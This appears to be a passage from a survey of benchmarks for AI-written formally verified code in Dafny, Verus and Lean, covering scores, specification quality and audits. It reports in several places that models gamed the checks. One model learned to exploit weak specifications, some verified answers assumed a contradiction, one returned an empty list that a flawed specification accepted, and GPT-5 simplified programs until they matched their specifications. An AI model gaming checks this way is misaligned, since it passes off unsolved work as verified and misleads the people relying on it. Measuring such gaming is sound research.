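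On a random sample of 101 tasks, Sonnet proved 121 of 406 theorems (30%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 74 (18%). *Vero* (2026), a later benchmark of whole Lean projects, counts only fully solved tasks, because counting theorems separately rewards proving the easy ones and because an unproved theorem may mean that the code is wrong.

Bursuc and colleagues report FVAPPS separately because its weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions. They did not run the tasks' unit tests, which might have caught some of those solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of FVAPPS, and the model union was 41.8%. Since FVAPPS makes up almost two thirds of the Lean tasks, including it would have raised the Lean union from 26.8% to about 36%. But Claude Opus 4.1 did worse on FVAPPS than on the other Lean tasks, solving 6.1% compared with 10.7%.

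### Why models did better in Dafny

The gap between Dafny and Lean has several possible causes. Tan attributes it to the automation of Dafny's solver. Bursuc and colleagues add that models had been trained on Lean mainly through mathematics, and that a person writing Lean can always see the state of the proof, while the models they tested got feedback only a few times per task. For Verus, they point to overflow and other machine-level details, and to the fact that Verus is newer than Dafny and has fewer examples to learn from.

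One small result counts somewhat against the shortage of examples as an explanation. The forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes translating 26 of the Dafny tasks into SPARK, a verifiable subset of the language Ada. A model with 30 billion parameters, running on a desktop computer, solved 25 of them, although SPARK is hardly a mainstream language either. But 26 tasks are too few to settle the question.

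Another possibility is that the Dafny tasks were easier. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the vericoding benchmark. The task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most elements one can pick from an array, in order, so that each is larger than the one before. The Dafny and Verus specifications require only that the result lie between 0 and the length of the array, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The Lean specification requires the correct length. Tan also found that a model trained on Dafny tasks made from APPS learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems.

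Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri, released in February 2026, to remove this difference. Formal methods specialists wrote specifications for 77 textbook algorithms, with the same meaning in all three languages. The problems are harder than most in the vericoding benchmark because the proofs often depend on a property of a whole data structure. In a red-black tree, for instance, proving that one rearrangement keeps the elements in order is fairly easy, but proving that insertion keeps the entire tree balanced is much harder.

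After verification, AlgoVeri has another language model read the description and the answer and judge whether the program uses the requested algorithm. This second check is needed because a specification for sorting accepts any correct sorting method, so a model asked for quicksort could write bubble sort, which is slower but simpler. The judge also looks for cheating and rejects answers that just call a library function. The table gives the share of problems verified, followed by the share that also passed this second check.

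| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 15 rounds | 41.6% / 30.5% | 7.8% / 6.5% | 5.2% / 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

Every model did best in Dafny, so easier tasks cannot explain the whole gap. Gemini 3 Flash verified almost three times as many problems in Verus as in Lean, while GPT-OSS-120B verified twice as many in Lean as in Verus, so the 2025 ranking of Verus above Lean does not hold in general. Zhao and colleagues admit that specifications written to match across languages can be unnatural in Lean, which may have lowered its scores.

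The judge rejected 28% of Gemini 3 Flash's verified Dafny programs, 27% of GPT-5 mini's and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's, as well as half of GPT-5.3 Codex's verified Lean programs. Some were cheats, such as programs that assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others left out a part of the algorithm that makes it fast. These still meet their specifications, so the judge rejected them for not following instructions rather than for a faulty proof. The verified share is the better figure for comparing vericoding scores across benchmarks, provided that the cheats are removed.

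Gemini 3 Flash made different errors in each language. In Dafny it corrected its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on failed proofs. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds, probably because the model had to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean it kept citing nonexistent lemmas and often failed to apply real ones. These differences support the explanations based on automation and on unfamiliar syntax. Results on graph algorithms were poor in all three languages.

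Yao tested how much of the low score in Lean came from the test procedure. He first ran the original loop on 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, with five attempts and the models' reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, close to GPT-5's 22.5% on the same tasks in 2025. He then turned reasoning on, kept all earlier attempts in the conversation, and let the model search Lean's mathematical library for lemmas. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with 50.

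A 2026 model could therefore solve most of these tasks, but the 2025 procedure obscured this. In 2025, GPT-5 solved about 72% of the Dafny tasks from the same three sources. Yao did not rerun the Dafny versions, whose scores would presumably have risen too, so his results do not measure how much of the gap remains.

### Scores in late 2026

In November, nine months after AlgoVeri's release, *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, had solved all 77 of the benchmark's Lean problems, writing both the programs and their proofs. The model had no special training for the task. At list prices, the runs cost about $0.09 per problem, including failed runs.

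The best Lean result in February was 26.0% verified, or 20 problems. This is the right figure to compare with Ganguly and colleagues' result because they also count every proof that the checker accepts, although the budgets differ greatly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 66 problems on what they call the first attempt, which could last up to 10,000 turns with no time limit. The median problem took 49 minutes in total. Even so, verifying red-black trees and graph algorithms in Lean, which seemed nearly impossible at the start of the year, now takes few resources.

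In Dafny, Breen and colleagues tried competition-programming problems in June 2026. Their system verified solutions to 75 of 100 easy problems and 52 of 100 medium ones. They then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran the competition's original tests:

| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

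None of the 127 programs failed by giving a wrong answer. Python's slowness accounts for some of the timeouts, but one would also expect this pattern from models that are free to choose the program that is easiest to prove. The postconditions describe the output and not the running time, so a very slow program can satisfy them.

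## Writing the specification from a plain-language description

DafnyBench and the vericoding benchmarks supply a formal specification, so the verifier can grade the answer. When the model also has to write the specification, the verifier cannot grade the answer alone, because no verifier can check whether a specification matches what the person meant. Dafny can compare code with a specification because both have exact meanings, which a request such as "return the largest element" lacks.

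Benchmark builders check the model's specification indirectly by comparing it with something else, such as the code, a human-written specification, or examples of right and wrong outputs. Every such comparison misses some mistakes, and some also reject good specifications.

### Too weak and too strong

`Largest` with only the upper-bound postcondition is too weak, because it admits wrong programs. A specification can also be too strong, meaning that it rejects right ones. Suppose that a model takes "largest" to mean "larger than every other element" and writes:

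```dafny
ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m &&
  (forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && j != k ==> a[j] < m)
```

No value of `m` satisfies this for an array holding 3 and 3, since neither element is larger than the other. The specification is too strong, so Dafny would reject every method, including the correct one.

Adding a restriction to a precondition, unlike adding one to a postcondition, weakens the specification. Changing `a.Length > 0` to `a.Length > 1` makes the specification too weak, because the method may then return anything for a one-element array. Deleting the precondition makes the specification too strong, because no method can return an element of an empty array.

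Specifications that are too weak are usually harder to notice than ones that are too strong. An overly strong specification makes correct code fail verification, while a weak one only makes the proof easier.

Papers usually call the two properties soundness and completeness, but they differ on which is which. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls a specification sound if it admits only correct programs (it is not too weak) and complete if it admits every correct program (it is not too strong). *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses the two words the other way round.

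### Checking that code, comments and specification agree

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) proposed a check that needs no reference answer. It tests whether a program, its specification and its docstring (a comment describing what the program does) all agree. The idea is that a mistake in one will usually conflict with the other two.

Their running example is a Dafny method almost identical to `Largest`. One of Clover's six checks is ordinary verification, in which Dafny proves that the code meets the specification. In the other five, GPT-4 sees one of the three texts and has to reconstruct another:

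| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 writes | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Code | Both programs give the same outputs on five inputs |
| Docstring | Code | Both programs give the same outputs on five inputs |
| Docstring | Specification | Dafny proves the two specifications equivalent |
| Specification | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the two mean the same |
| Code | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the two mean the same |

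Sun and colleagues tried this on 60 textbook programs. Each had a correct version and four faulty ones, all of which Dafny verified. With up to ten tries per check, Clover accepted 52 of the correct versions (87%) and none of the 240 faulty ones. Most of the wrong rejections came from GPT-4's errors in Dafny syntax. Clover also rejected nine of 33 programs from dafny-synthesis, six of which contained errors.

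Some individual checks are much weaker than all the checks combined. In one set of 60 faulty versions, only the specification had changed, and it was too weak. Rebuilding the code from the specification should expose this fault, but it did so in only 16 cases. GPT-4 presumably produced the intended program even though the specification no longer required it. Rebuilding the specification from the docstring caught all 60, because Dafny compares the two specifications and accepts only a proof.

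Clover therefore relies heavily on the docstring, which has to determine a single output for every input, and few real requests are that precise. Sun and colleagues also admit that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information when it compared docstrings. If a model misreads a docstring, its reconstruction may well repeat the misreading.

### Proving that the specification allows only one answer

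Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, replaced the comparison between specification and code with a proof in both directions. Dafny already proves that the code meets the specification. The reverse proof has to show that the specification permits nothing except what the code does. For a version of `Largest` with only the upper-bound postcondition, the test would look like this:

```dafny
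method CheckLargest(a: array<int>)
  requires a.Length > 0
{
  var x: int := *;
  assume forall p :: 0 <= p < a.Length ==> a[p] <= x;
  var m := Largest(a);
  assert m == x;
}
```

The star gives `x` an arbitrary value, and the `assume` line keeps only the values that satisfy the postcondition. Dafny then has to prove that `x` equals the method's result. It cannot, because `x` might be one more than the largest element, so the specification fails the test. Zeng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a method returns the larger of two numbers but its postcondition mentions only one of them.

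Dafny ignores a method's body when verifying calls to it, so this test checks whether any two values that satisfy the postconditions must be equal. The full specification of `Largest` passes. But a good specification fails if the task has several right answers, as when a method returns the position of a largest element and two elements tie.

Only 43% of DafnyBench's programs pass the test, compared with 61% of Clover's and 76% of those in dafny-synthesis. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign of serious quality problems in the older benchmarks. But some programs may fail because Dafny can't prove a true equality without more hints.

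Code and specification can also match each other without matching the request. If the request is to find the largest element of an array, a method that returns `a[0]`, with the postcondition `m == a[0]`, passes in both directions but is wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which one model translates the specification back into English and another compares the result with the original request. This step has the same weakness as Clover's docstring comparison.

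On the new algorithmic problems, with four attempts each, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching code and specification, at 2.65%. In many of these answers, the model had simplified the program until the two matched, and the result did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.8% of Clover's textbook problems but none of the new ones.

### Proving equivalence to a hidden specification

A benchmark can avoid agreement on the wrong thing by hiding a reference specification from the model while the model writes its own. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this in Lean for 161 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. People wrote the references, which took about 25 minutes per problem plus 15 minutes of review.

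A CLEVER problem has four steps. The model first reads the description and writes a specification. It then sees the reference specification and proves that the two are equivalent. Next it writes the program. Finally, it proves that the program meets the reference specification, so the program's grade doesn't depend on the quality of the model's own specification.

One problem is to add two integers. The reference requires that `result - x - y = 0`, a roundabout form that Thakur and colleagues chose so that a model could not copy the program out of the specification. A model wrote the specification `result = x + y`. It then had to prove:

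```lean
∀ impl, (∀ x y, reference impl x y) ↔ (∀ x y, generated impl x y)
```

This states that any program `impl` meets the reference for all inputs exactly when it meets the model's specification for all inputs. The proof rearranges each equation into the other.

In 2025 this was the only problem that any model completed from start to finish. With ten minutes per problem, the best system proved three of its 161 specifications equivalent to the reference, and the best system on the programming half proved 14 programs correct. The specification result is hard to interpret because between 71% and 87% of the specifications compiled, but even a good one scores nothing if the model cannot finish the equivalence proof. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes this objection and calls CLEVER's signal sparse.

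By 2026 agents could do most of the proofs, which made it possible to see what else the method gets wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agents on all 161 problems. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, proved 59 of its specifications equivalent to the reference in its first run. It ran out of time on four, and gave these reasons for the other 98:

| Reason that the specifications were not equivalent | Problems |
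|---|---|
| The reference was wrong | 66 |
| Both were defensible readings of the description | 22 |
| The model's own specification was wrong | 9 |
| Both were wrong | 1 |

Most of these verdicts held up, even though blaming the reference can excuse a model's own failure. After all their runs, Sosso and colleagues listed 80 flawed references, and Thakur and colleagues reviewed the list and accepted every entry.

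Descriptions with more than one defensible reading are a harder problem, because two specifications can differ without either being wrong. "Return the largest element of the list" leaves open what should happen for an empty list. One specification might exclude empty lists with a precondition, while another might require the answer 0. A program that returns 7 for an empty list meets only the specification with the precondition, so the two are not equivalent. Most of the mismatches that Sosso and colleagues classified concerned how to handle edge cases like this.

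They tried to fix this by asking Claude for every interpretation the description allowed for each of 105 problems it had not solved in its previous run. Claude wrote 290 candidate specifications, but only 15 matched the reference, and these covered 11 problems.

The equivalence theorem also has a flaw. It is true whenever the reference and the model's specification are both impossible to satisfy, even if they have nothing else in common, because both sides of the `↔` are then false for every `impl`. Claude proved two such equivalences, both on problems with flawed reference material. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications one input at a time, or requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

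### Testing a specification on examples

VERINA has 189 Lean tasks with reference specifications, but it can grade a specification without an equivalence proof. Ye and colleagues write the comparison as four implications. Let `P` and `Q` be the reference precondition and postcondition, and `P'` and `Q'` the model's, with input `x` and output `y`:

| | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Not too weak | `P(x) ⇒ P'(x)` | `P(x) ∧ Q'(x,y) ⇒ Q(x,y)` |
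| Not too strong | `P'(x) ⇒ P(x)` | `P(x) ∧ Q(x,y) ⇒ Q'(x,y)` |

The implications in the top row require the model's specification to cover every valid input and reject every output that the reference rejects. Those in the bottom row require it to cover only valid inputs and accept every output that the reference accepts.

The grader checks these implications on test cases. For example, one task is to remove the element at index `k` from an array, and the reference precondition is `k < s.size`. If a model writes `k < s.size - 1`, the specification is too weak because the precondition excludes a valid input, such as a test case with five elements and `k = 4`. If the model writes `k < s.size + 1`, the specification is too strong because the precondition allows an invalid input, such as `k = 5` with the same array.

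Lean can often work out directly whether an implication holds for a given test. If the formula still contains a "for all" or "there exists", Lean tests many random values to look for a counterexample. Sometimes this is inconclusive, and the grader returns "unknown". Ye and colleagues report these unknown results as a range around the score. Sosso and colleagues describe a version that first tries a language model as prover, though the model rarely settles the question.

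Passing tests does not prove that a specification is right. A VERINA task typically has five tests with correct outputs and 12 with invalid inputs or wrong outputs, so a specification that is wrong only in unusual cases may pass. CLEVER's method can instead reject a correct specification, because it fails any specification that lacks a proof.

The best model in the 2026 conference version of *VERINA* was OpenAI's o3. With one attempt per task, it wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but a successful proof for only 4.9%.

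Ye and colleagues also have the model write its code and specification independently in end-to-end tasks. Otherwise it could write a program `f` and the specification `result = f x`. The proof would be trivial, and any bug in the program would be in the specification too.

### Running the postcondition on wrong outputs

VeriContest applies testing on a much larger scale, to 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Xie and colleagues wrote the Verus specifications partly by hand and partly with a coding agent under expert review. Their tool Post2Exe translates a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. For example, a condition on every element of an array becomes a loop over the array. The translated postcondition should accept all the correct outputs and reject all the wrong ones. A typical problem has about 270 correct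 outputs and 2,600 wrong ones. The wrong outputs come from programs with deliberate bugs or from small changes to correct outputs.

Post2Exe caught a mistake in the team's own specification for problem 34 on the practice site LeetCode. The task is to find the first and last positions of a target value in a sorted array, and to return `[-1, -1]` if the target does not occur. Take the array `[5, 7, 7, 8]` and the target 7. The right answer is `[1, 2]`, but the original specification also accepted outputs such as `[-9, -8]`:

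| Condition in the specification | Why `[-9, -8]` passes |
|---|---|
| The result has two entries | It has two |
| If the target is absent, both entries are -1 | The target is present |
| If the first entry is -1, the target is absent | The first entry is -9 |
| If the first entry is at least 0, it is the target's first position | The first entry is negative |
| If the second entry is at least 0, it is the target's last position | The second entry is negative |
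| Either both entries are -1 or neither is | Neither is |
| If the first entry is at least 0, it is no larger than the second | The first entry is negative |

Almost every condition begins with "if", and `[-9, -8]` triggers none of them. The specification covers entries of -1 and entries of 0 or more, but it doesn't rule out other values. The correction requires each entry to be -1 or at least 0. When the target is present, an entry of -1 is now impossible, so both entries must be the true positions.

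A reader could easily overlook this gap in the specification. Ordinary tests of the program would not reveal it, because the program never returns `[-9, -8]`. Verification did not reveal it because a correct program also satisfies a weak specification.

Post2Exe can translate 85% of VeriContest's postconditions. It cannot handle a "for all" with no upper limit, for example, because the resulting loop would never end. Harder problems use such constructs more often. On LeetCode, it cannot translate the postconditions of 5% of easy problems and 18% of hard ones. When Post2Exe cannot translate a postcondition, experts compare the model's version with the reference by eye. For preconditions, GPT-5.5 tries to prove that the model's version is equivalent to the reference, and if it fails, experts decide whether they are equivalent.

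### End-to-end tasks

An end-to-end answer in VeriContest passes only if the specification matches the reference, the program passes its tests within a time limit, and Verus accepts the proof. Xie and colleagues also test each stage separately. In the proof stage, the model gets the reference specification and code and adds only the proof. The table shows five of their ten models, with one attempt per problem. The last column is calculated from the three stage scores.

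| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | End-to-end | Product of the three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 57.16% | 13.82% | 6.76% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 22.56% | 12.92% | 3.68% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 27.24% | 12.52% | 3.58% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84% | 17.30% | 13.52% | 3.48% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.05% | 12.13% | 5.47% | 1.29% | 0.6% |

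These scores come from the paper's November 2026 revision and differ from those in the May version.

Multiplying GPT-5.5's stage scores gives 7.7%, which is close to its end-to-end score, but the comparison is rough. Multiplying assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the next. Problems that are easy to specify are often easy to prove too, which pushes the end-to-end score above the product. That may be why the other four models scored higher end to end than the product of their stage scores.

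The end-to-end task also differs from the separate stages. The model proves its own program, so it can choose one that is easy to verify, but it has to write everything in the part of Rust that Verus supports, while the code stage allows plain Rust. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score, 5.3% to 8.3%, also includes 7.7%. The results therefore give no clear sign that combining the stages is harder than the stages themselves. Of the three stages, all five models score lowest on the proof.

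Many specifications failed because of syntax errors, which the models had no chance to correct. These errors account for 72% of GPT-5.5's failures at this stage. Of the GPT-5.5 specifications that Verus could parse, about 83% were right. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is only about 42%, so it also got the meaning wrong much more often.

In the end-to-end task, for example, Claude answered LeetCode 34 with a correct binary search but proved only one postcondition, that the result has two entries. Verus accepted the proof and the program passed every test, so only the check on the specification exposed the weak specification. GPT-5.5 wrote a far better specification for the same problem, but its proof failed. A benchmark based only on verifier acceptance would have ranked Claude's answer higher.

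VerifyThisBench grades this way. Deng and colleagues took 154 tasks from an annual contest that gives people 90 minutes for each challenge, and asked models to solve them in seven verification tools. An answer passes if the tool reports no errors. The only check on whether the specification fits the description is the model's own assessment, which does not affect the pass rate. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall result, passing 3.62% of the tasks on the first attempt and 9.37% after four rounds of error messages. Some of these answers may have trivial specifications, so the true success rate could be lower.

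VeriBench, another end-to-end benchmark in Lean, starts from a Python program instead of a description, according to Xie and colleagues. This removes much of the ambiguity, because the program already determines what happens in unusual cases.

Giving models a formal specification made their code worse in VeriContest, though Ye and colleagues found that it helped in Lean. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code for 95% of the VeriContest problems when given only the description, 81% when given both the description and the specification, and 77% when given only the specification. Models often copied types such as `int`, which exist only in Verus specifications, into the executable program. Some also turned a "for all" directly into a loop, and the program ran out of time.

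### Later scores for specifications

Proof scores have risen a great deal since these benchmarks appeared, and agents have now proved all of VeriContest's problems. The best later evidence on specifications is the study by Sosso and colleagues. Their agents could run Lean, search its library and revise their work, while VeriContest's single-answer test allowed none of this. The table counts a problem as solved if any of an agent's runs succeeded (two runs, or three for Claude).

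| Agent's model | Specification judged valid | Specification proved equivalent to the reference | Program proved against the agent's own valid specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% | 90.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% | 75.2% |

The last column leaves out four problems that can't be solved because of errors in CLEVER's fixed parts. Two of these problems depend on unsolved questions in mathematics. Under CLEVER's original end-to-end rule, which requires the specification to be equivalent to the reference, the best agent solved 59 of the 161 problems, compared with one problem in 2025.

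Claude's specifications score 99% or 42%, depending on the method. The 42% is clearly unfair, because half of the references are wrong. The 99% depends on the agents' own judgement of what counts as a valid reading. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but Thakur and colleagues confirmed only the verdicts on the benchmark. A safer figure is 81%, since Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference on 65 of the 80 problems with sound references. That is a minimum, because some of the other 15 specifications were reasonable readings that differed from the reference.

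Models can therefore specify short, familiar functions well. HumanEval's exercises have been public since 2021, and nearly all are simpler than VeriContest's problems, so these scores are weak evidence of how well models can specify larger programs.

Several benchmarks from 2026 focus on specifications, including *VerusEval* (2026) and Verus-SpecGym, both for Verus. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) has the model write a specification and then a program based on it, and gives each task obligations that the specification should meet. Sosso and colleagues recommend resolving ambiguity before grading. A model would point out the different ways to read a description, and the benchmark's builders would revise the text until only one remained.

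## Collecting problems with trustworthy specifications

Little verified software exists, so benchmark builders cannot collect it in bulk as they do ordinary code. DafnyBench scraped publicly available programs, which included coursework and near-copies. Other builders use models to translate problems from one language to another, which can change what a specification means. Others write new specifications, which can contain logical errors that even experts overlook.

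### Translating specifications with a language model

To make the translated tasks in the vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues gave a model a specification with labelled parts and had it rewrite the specification in Dafny, Verus or Lean. The target language's tools then checked the file, which had placeholders for the code and proof. If the tools reported errors, the model received them along with its earlier attempts and tried again, up to a fixed number of times. Bursuc and colleagues expected this to work better than translating whole programs, since specifications are usually easier to translate than code. When they translated 172 Verus tasks into Lean, 99.4% succeeded.

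A translation can compile and still lose the meaning of the original. For example, one Dafny task takes text that describes a grid, and its precondition relies on helper functions without bodies, including one that splits the text into lines. The model that translated the task into Verus made up the bodies. Its line splitter returns "dummy" for every input, and the translated precondition is `true`. To catch such cases, Bursuc and colleagues used a model to compare each translation with its source and look for lost conditions, default values in place of function bodies, and postconditions reduced to `ensures true`.

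Compilation, formatting and quality checks cut the benchmark from 12,504 tasks to 10,868. Of the 1,636 rejected tasks, 709 came from FVAPPS, 486 from the Dafny tasks derived from DafnyBench, and 347 from the Dafny and Verus versions of APPS problems. Bursuc and colleagues publish the non-compiling specifications in a separate folder for anyone who wants to repair them.

To find near-duplicates, a program turns each task's description and specification into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then flags tasks whose numbers are close. In one flagged pair, both tasks are to count the multiples of a number in a given range, but the names all differ. A flag lowers a task's quality score but does not remove the task. Just under a quarter of the Dafny and Verus tasks are flagged, as are about 30% of the Lean tasks outside FVAPPS. These figures are averages of the published rates,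 weighted by the size of each group. Some of the duplication is deliberate, because the 62 BigNum tasks are variations on 13 functions. Still, the Dafny score covers 2,334 tasks but fewer independent problems.

### How the audit changes the meaning of a score

Bursuc and colleagues then read a sample of about 125 successful answers, five for each combination of language and source. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. The Verus problems came mostly from translation, while some of the weak Lean specifications were already weak in the source. The Dafny sample had the fewest problems.

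If these rates held for all successes, about a quarter of the solved tasks would not match the problem the builders intended. For Verus, the share of tasks solved by at least one model would fall from 44.3% to about 34%. This correction is rough because the sample is small and gives a source with 58 tasks the same weight as one with 581. The audit also pools the three languages, although Verus had more translation errors than Dafny.

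Bursuc and colleagues point out that a task with a faulty specification is still a valid vericoding task, only a different one. This defence is fair for ranking models, since they all receive the same file. It is weaker when someone reads 82% as the share of ordinary programming problems for which a model can write a verified program. Faulty specifications also matter for comparisons between languages, because a problem may have a full specification in one language and an empty one in another.

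The audit covered only tasks that a model had solved. A specification that is too weak makes a task easier to solve, so weak specifications are probably rarer among the unsolved tasks. Specifications that are too strong would be among the unsolved tasks, so the audit would have missed them.

### Building problems with experts and a coding agent

Xie and colleagues began building VeriContest with 91 problems from the practice sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Four people with a background in formal methods wrote the specification, code and proof for each problem. They submitted each program to the site's own judge, which runs hidden tests, and checked the proof with Verus.

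A coding agent, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex, then expanded the set to 1,006 problems. Xie and colleagues gave it lemmas, proof templates and an index of example proofs drawn from the first 91 problems. For each new problem, the agent wrote a specification from the description, adapted a program from user-posted solutions, and tried to prove it correct. If it had no proof after 20 minutes, a person either gave it advice or finished the proof by hand. After another 20 minutes without success, the researchers dropped the problem.

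At least two experts reviewed every problem, at about seven minutes per problem. A third compared their verdicts, and any disagreement went to discussion. In total, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, or 13% of the benchmark:

| How the error came to light | Specifications corrected |
|---|---|
| Expert review of the agent's work | 45 |
| Running the postcondition on wrong outputs (Post2Exe) | 60 |
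| Manual review of postconditions that Post2Exe cannot translate | 13 |
| Separate review of preconditions by two experts | 14 |

The 60 incomplete postconditions are the most worrying because an earlier expert review missed them. Manual review can also be inconclusive, since the two reviewers initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate.

One such disagreement concerned LeetCode 1276, where the task is to find how many large and small burgers exactly use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices. The answer is a pair of numbers, or an empty list if no combination works. The original specification required only that if the result has two entries, a solution exists, so a program could satisfy it by always returning the empty list. The corrected specification requires the result to have two entries if and only if a solution exists.

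### How the selection makes the benchmark easier

Xie and colleagues could keep only problems that Verus can express and that somebody managed to prove. They screened 3,106 LeetCode problems and 548 from Codeforces, and excluded 2,294, mainly because they involved features Verus does not support, such as floating-point arithmetic, or complex data structures, such as priority queues. Another 354 problems passed the screening but had no proof when time ran out. Nearly half of these needed a proof that a greedy or dynamic-programming method finds the best possible answer, which means showing that no alternative is better.

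Both steps removed hard problems more often than easy ones:

| LeetCode difficulty | Before screening | After screening | Finished benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25.8% | 40.2% | 49.7% |
| Medium | 50.5% | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Hard | 23.7% | 16.3% | 8.4% |

These shares imply that about 60% of the hard problems attempted ended without a proof, compared with about 6% of the easy ones. A VeriContest score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on the hardest competition problems. It is also less surprising that agents have since proved the whole benchmark, because an early-2026 agent could already prove every problem in it with up to 20 minutes of human help.

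### Why a reference proof matters

A reference proof shows that a problem can be solved. If a problem has no reference proof and every model fails it, the score doesn't show whether the problem is very hard or impossible.

Some published tasks have specifications that no program can meet. *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes a system for writing verified programs with loops and variables, let its agents answer a VERINA task by proving the task impossible. The agents proved this for 12 tasks with every model tested except Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with which they proved it for 11. VERINA has 189 tasks, so a system that could not give this answer would score at most 94%.

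CLEVER has complete correctness proofs for only four of its 161 problems. Problem 123 concerns the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Sosso and colleagues found that proving any solution correct would in effect require proving the Collatz conjecture, which states that this process reaches 1 from every starting number. Problem 160 includes a helper function that mishandles division by zero, and the model may not edit it.

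Reference proofs may also be unfinished. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) used a model to draft Lean reference files for Python programs and a second person to review them. In the part used for the main results, about 57% of the reference theorems have a complete proof, and the rest still contain `sorry`. The paper reports a quality score for the references next to each agent's score, and a separate analysis of only the tasks with complete references, so readers can at least see how much of the benchmark is known to be solvable.

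A reference proof does not show that the specification is right. In VeriContest, the site's judge accepts the program and Verus proves that it meets the specification, so the specification cannot be too strong to admit that program, but it could still be too weak. Of the 81 CLEVER problems that Sosso and colleagues traced to a flawed reference specification or helper, Claude still wrote a program and a valid proof for 34, including 13 of the 17 where the flaw made the specification weaker.

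### Errors found after release

CLEVER's references were the work of people who wrote and reviewed each one by hand, and half of them turned out to be flawed. Sosso and colleagues attribute 48 of the 80 flawed specifications to traps in the Lean language, and most of the others to a misreading of the description. The commonest trap, with 15 cases, is writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". For the largest-element example, the two versions would be:

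```lean
∀ l, l ≠ [] ∧ largest l ∈ l     -- wrong
∀ l, l ≠ [] → largest l ∈ l     -- intended
```

The intended line requires a correct result whenever the list is not empty. The wrong line also asserts that every list is not empty, which is false, so no program can satisfy that line.

Missing brackets caused another 12 errors. Bursuc and colleagues show a similar problem in a CLEVER task that asks for the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. Besides sortedness, the specification requires:

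```lean
∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1
```

The author presumably meant that `result` has the same elements as `l`, and that each occurs once. Lean groups everything to the right of `↔` together, so `x` must be in the result exactly when it is in `l` and also occurs once in the result. The empty list always satisfies this, because it contains no `x` and every count is 0, which makes both sides of the equivalence false. A model returned the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. The task's own example, whose answer is a list of six numbers, would have exposed the mistake.

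Automatic tests can find some of these errors quickly. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes running the reference specifications of both benchmarks on many inputs to check whether the precondition and postcondition hold on known correct examples, and whether the specification allows more than one output. Without using a language model, the tests found 13 faulty specifications in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER within a day on a laptop. An automated prover raised the VERINA count to 16, or 8.5%, but took about eight hours, compared with nine minutes for the tests that found the first 13. VERINA's builders have addressed 15 of the 16.

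For CLEVER, these tests found 18 faulty entries and the later audit by agents found 80. The agents also read the description and argued about what it meant, which a test on examples cannot do. Sosso and colleagues recommend using both methods before release.

Breen and colleagues ran a related check on 250 Dafny specifications for competition problems, which a model had drafted and people had reviewed. They tried to verify useless programs against the specifications, including programs that always return a constant or an empty output. None verified, although the constant-output check worked for only 234 of the specifications. The check would be good at catching mistakes like the one in the sorted-list task. It can miss others, because Dafny may reject a useless program that meets the specification if the proof needs a hint.

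### Problems that models may have seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's problems or answers. Nearly every benchmark here starts from public material, such as HumanEval's exercises or LeetCode problems, which have many published solutions.

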